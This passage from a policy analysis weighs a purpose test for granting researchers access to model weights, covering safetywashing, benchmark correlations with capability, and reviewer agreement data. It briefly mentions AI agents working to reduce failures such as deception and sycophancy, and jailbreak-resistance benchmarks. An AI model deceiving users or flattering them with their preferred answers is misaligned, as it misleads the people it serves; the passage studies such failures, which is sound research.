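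Delays would be worse if every developer ran its own version of the test, because this would create the duplication that the Royal Statistical Society feared under the UK scheme. A team comparing models from four companies might have to make the same case four times, and could get four different answers. This is a good argument for one shared body, although each company would still need to agree on how to provide access securely.

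A purpose test might also favour established topics, because applicants can explain why a regulator needs to know about biological weapons much more easily than why anyone needs a new theory of how models represent ideas. Harrington and Vermeulen note that OpenAI and Cohere, another AI developer, told applicants what research areas most interested the companies, which may have influenced what researchers chose to study.

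The UK grounds leave more room for unusual research than a list of favoured topics would, because a project can qualify by extending understanding or checking earlier work, and reviewers don't rank the grounds. However, if the number of projects were limited, reviewers would have to rank the projects, and would probably prefer those on familiar risks. They could reserve a few places for unusual proposals and choose among the qualified ones by lottery.

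The most serious objection is that a convincing statement is too easy to write. The UK Statistics Authority reports that researchers "often struggle with articulating public good", and it publishes examples to help them. The examples help honest researchers who don't write well, but the start-up could also use them to make its compression project look like safety research. A large organisation could also pay someone to write its application, so the test might reward experience with forms more than useful research.

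Reviewers could make bluffing harder by asking the start-up for things they can check, such as the names of safety researchers who want to use its method and a commitment to release the method free of charge. If the start-up refused, reviewers would have a reason to doubt its stated purpose. They should still expect to make mistakes, so it matters what a successful bluffer would gain. A mistake could be irreversible if accreditation came with a copy of the weights, but if it came only with limited access on the developer's servers, the developer could end that access as soon as someone noticed the mistake.

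## Whether reviewers can tell safety research from capability research

A purpose test for AI research would work only if reviewers could distinguish projects that mainly make AI safer from those that mainly make it more capable. This is hard because the same method often does both. Suppose a team finds a way to make a model state fewer falsehoods. Users would be less likely to get bad medical advice, but the model would also be a better product and might be better at planning a cyberattack.

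Applicants also choose which of these effects to write about. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They think it happens partly because people assume anything from a safety team is safety research, and partly because companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants. Access to model weights would give applicants another reason to do it. Not everyone who does this is dishonest; the start-up with the compression project might believe it is helping safety researchers.

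Some organisations already use the distinction to choose their own work. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page rules out research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. But an applicant may have a good reason to mislead a reviewer, a problem an organisation is unlikely to face when it judges its own projects.

### An attempt to measure the overlap

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, wanted to replace arguments about what counts as safety research with data. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of capability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its total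 on that combination:

> **Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂**

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers then ranked the models twice, by capability and by safety, and calculated how closely the rankings matched (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is reversed. The average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to distinguish from another test of capability. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results:

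| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
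| Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a company could improve its "safety" scores on them just by training a larger model. On others, such as the last two in the table, more capable models tended to be less safe.

A project's topic doesn't show whether it is safety or capability research either. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. One older robustness benchmark, ANLI, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while the three sets of jailbreaks had negative correlations. A reviewer who saw only "adversarial robustness" on a form could not tell which kind of work the applicant had in mind. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to whether a benchmark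 measures safety separately from capability. They compared arguments with the data but did not ask people to make predictions, so it is unclear how badly a careful reviewer would do.

These results are of limited use for judging a project. They describe benchmarks across models from 2024 or earlier, not the effect of a new method. The companies that spend most on capability may also spend most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work were separate. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out research on transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so reviewers can learn little from the study about interpretability projects.

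A more direct approach is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying a method. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported doing something like this with AI agents that worked as alignment researchers. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods they found reduced these failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general capability. This shows that researchers can sometimes separate a method's effect on safety from its effect on capability once they have results.

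Reviewers must decide before there are any results, but they could make these measurements a condition of continued access. Ren and colleagues are sceptical about relying on norms like this, because researchers in earlier fields drifted back to measures that rewarded capability. A condition that reviewers enforce might hold up better, but it would still miss effects that appear only later, in other people's models.

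### How well experts judge safety proposals

The closest evidence on reviewers' judgement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can pick the better of two safety research proposals. Building it first required measuring how far human experts agree.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, they treated that researcher's preference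 as the correct answer.

Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion supported that answer 77% of the time. This figure depends heavily on which judgements are included. Agreement was only 53%, little better than chance, when the researchers compared proposals for the same question before any discussion and Baig and colleagues included judgements of every confidence level.

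The researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about how AI would behave (23% of disagreements) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. More time might have prevented some of these misreadings. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and the schedule in the paper supports that figure.

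The AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' answers 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models' results were all consistent with guessing. Some models also changed their stated preferences considerably when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals.

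Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A model that guessed would score below 50% about half the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score need not mean that its judgement is worse than random.

AI models do much better when there is an objective way to check their judgement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight problems in AI development, and the same AI agent ran the experiments for the models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best experts' scores with less than half the computing. Reviewers could therefore reasonably ask a model whether a proposed experiment is likely to work. Whether the project deserves access is a different kind of question, and *TASTE* gives little reason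 to leave it to a model.

### What 77% on pairs means for single projects

The 77% measures agreement, which is not the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

> **Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²**

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. So experts could be more accurate than their agreement suggests. But they could be less accurate, because people with similar training may share mistaken ideas and agree on the wrong answer.

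Judging a single project also differs from comparing two, because reviewers must decide how good a project has to be to be accepted. Two reviewers might agree that the study of deception is better than the compression project, but one might accept both and the other neither. And the benchmark contains only pairs that one expert thought were clearly different, whereas many real applications would be borderline.

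Finally, all the proposals in this study were meant to be about safety, and the researchers judged how good they were, so nobody had to recognise capability research. A commercial project may be easier to spot than a mediocre safety idea, or harder if a skilled applicant has disguised it. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of how well reviewers would sort requests for weights. It would be more relevant if a developer had room for only a few projects and reviewers had to rank the candidates.

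### How often reviewers agree elsewhere

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. In 2014, the organisers chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions to go to both committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They repeated the experiment in 2021 without the committees knowing about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. In 2014 the figure was 26%.

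The committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as in *TASTE*. But each committee accepted only about 23% of papers, so they would have agreed on 65% even if they had chosen at random. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.34, compared with 0.54 for *TASTE*, where chance agreement is 50%. As with the Office for Statistics Regulation's coders, who agreed 75% of the time, the raw percentage makes the judgements look more consistent than they were. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

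One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers looking for a few unsuitable projects among requests for model weights might be just as inconsistent, particularly if nobody has told them clearly what to look for.

The other concerns the very best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three, which is little better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. If a developer could give copies of its weights to only three teams out of 100, the choice among the good candidates might be close to a lottery anyway. This strengthens the case for filling some places by an actual lottery, which would at least be quick and hard to influence.

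Grant reviewers, like reviewers of requests for model weights, judge research that hasn't happened yet. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability. Choosing different reviewers would probably not help much. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and those picked by funders for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

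Adding reviewers is more effective, though expensive. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, and researchers usually call 0.75 good. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the number of reviewers whose average would reach 0.75 is:

> **n = 3(1 − r) / r**

Earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite put r between 0.17 and 0.37, which implies that a panel needs between six and 15 reviewers. Snell's *Menage a Quoi?* (2015) examined a Canadian fellowship competition and recommended five reviewers as a practical compromise between consistency and cost. The UK panel normally uses three or four.

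Some evidence is more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of applications to an EU research programme, even before discussing them. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognise weak applications than to pick the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgement on 81% to 82% of poorer applications, but on only 33% to 35% of top-scoring ones. Chance could explain part of that gap, because reviewers who reject most applications will often agree on a rejection. Still, a test that only has to exclude clearly unsuitable projects is probably more reliable than one that has to find the best.

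### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a developer receives 100 proposals, of which 90 are suitable and ten are not. Each reviewer judges suitable and unsuitable proposals correctly 77% of the time, and reviewers make mistakes independently. The 77% is only an illustration, for the reasons above.

A single reviewer would approve about 69 of the suitable projects and wrongly refuse 21. They would also refuse about eight of the unsuitable projects and wrongly approve two. Nearly three quarters of the refusals would be mistakes, because suitable projects far outnumber unsuitable ones.

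If two reviewers must both approve, a suitable project passes with probability 0.77², or 59%, and an unsuitable one with probability 0.23², or 5%. The table shows the average number of mistakes under this rule and some others:

| Rule | Suitable projects refused | Unsuitable projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 10 |
| One reviewer decides | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 36.6 | 0.5 |
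| Three reviewers must all approve | 48.9 | 0.1 |
| At least two of three must approve | 12.1 | 1.3 |

Approving everything produces the fewest mistakes in total, so review is worthwhile only if approving an unsuitable project is worse than refusing a suitable one. By these figures, a wrong approval would have to be at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal to justify having one reviewer. Requiring a second approval prevents about 1.8 more wrong approvals but adds 16 wrong refusals, or roughly nine for each wrong approval it prevents.

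Whether that is a good trade depends on what the researchers would get. If they would get a copy of the most capable model's weights, it could easily be worth refusing nine good projects to stop one bad one, because the developer can't take the copy back. If they would do supervised work on the developer's own servers, it probably isn't worth it, and a majority vote of three reviewers would be better. That rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer does. The UK panel requires every reviewer to approve, which is the strictest kind of rule in the table, although the panel can return a project for revision instead of refusing it.

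Extra reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes, and a persuasive statement that fools one may well fool another. If half of the unsuitable projects that got past the first reviewer also got past the second, about 1.2 would be approved instead of 0.5. A developer could reduce this problem by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a safety researcher and someone who has built commercial models, and having them reach their first judgements separately.

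If refused applicants could try again with one new reviewer each time, 99% of suitable projects would pass within three attempts. But so would 54% of unsuitable ones, even if the applicants changed nothing. Reviewers should therefore see any earlier refusals and the reasons for them, so that applicants have to fix the problem instead of resubmitting until they get a more lenient reviewer.
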